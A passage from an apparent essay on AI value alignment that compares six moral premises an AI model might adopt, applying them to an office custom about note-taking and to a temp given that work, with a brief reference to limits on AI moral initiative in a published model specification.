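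OpenAI's Model Spec, in versions from late 2025, limits moral initiative more directly. Models are to pursue only goals that follow from their instructions and the Spec itself, and are not to act as enforcers of law or morality. This would stop the assistant from campaigning against the custom, but the assistant would still have to work out what the manager meant by "the appropriate way".

### When the premises disagree

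Three of the six premises in the table below rule out the original custom, one allows it, and two give no clear answer. The premises also differ on a second case, the staff who gave all the notes to an agency temp. Suppose the temp dislikes the job but would rather do it than be out of work, and that nobody asked the temp's opinion.

| Premise: an AI ought to… | The custom | The temp | What a doubter would have to accept |
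|---|---|---|---|
| Find the bargain that benefits everyone most | Depends on what happens without a deal | Probably allowed | That people's starting positions are fair |
| Meet standards nobody could reasonably reject | Ruled out | Ruled out, unless the staff can give the temp a good reason | A shared view of which objections are reasonable |
| Follow principles from a fair process | Ruled out, if the losers are owed a justification | Ruled out, since the temp had no say | That everyone affected deserves a say |
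| Follow established norms, subject to review | Ruled out by the review | Gets no benefit of the doubt, because it is new | That old norms deserve some trust |
| Obey abstract moral axioms | Unclear | Unclear | The developers' choice of axioms |
| Respect a universal minimum | Allowed | Allowed | Very little |

(Anthropic's rule isn't in the table because it limits what an AI may do with its moral conclusions and doesn't supply them.)

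The universal minimum is the easiest premise to accept, but it helps Priya and the temp the least. The premises that protect them are harder for people who disagree to accept. A developer can combine premises, for example by building a moral floor into the base model and letting each office set its own rules through a fair process. But this doesn't avoid the choice between premises, because someone still has to decide whether temps belong in the process.

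Bargaining and fair process lead to different conclusions about the temp because the temp has no better job to go to, so almost any arrangement counts as a benefit. This problem will come up often. Someone who cares about mutual benefit can point out that the temp is glad to have the work, but a defender of fair process will answer that the temp would also have been glad of the same job with a turn off every other week, and that nobody offered it.

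People who accept quite different premises would support replacing the old custom with a rota, so the company can make that change without settling this dispute. But putting the temp's name in the calendar every week would mean taking a side.
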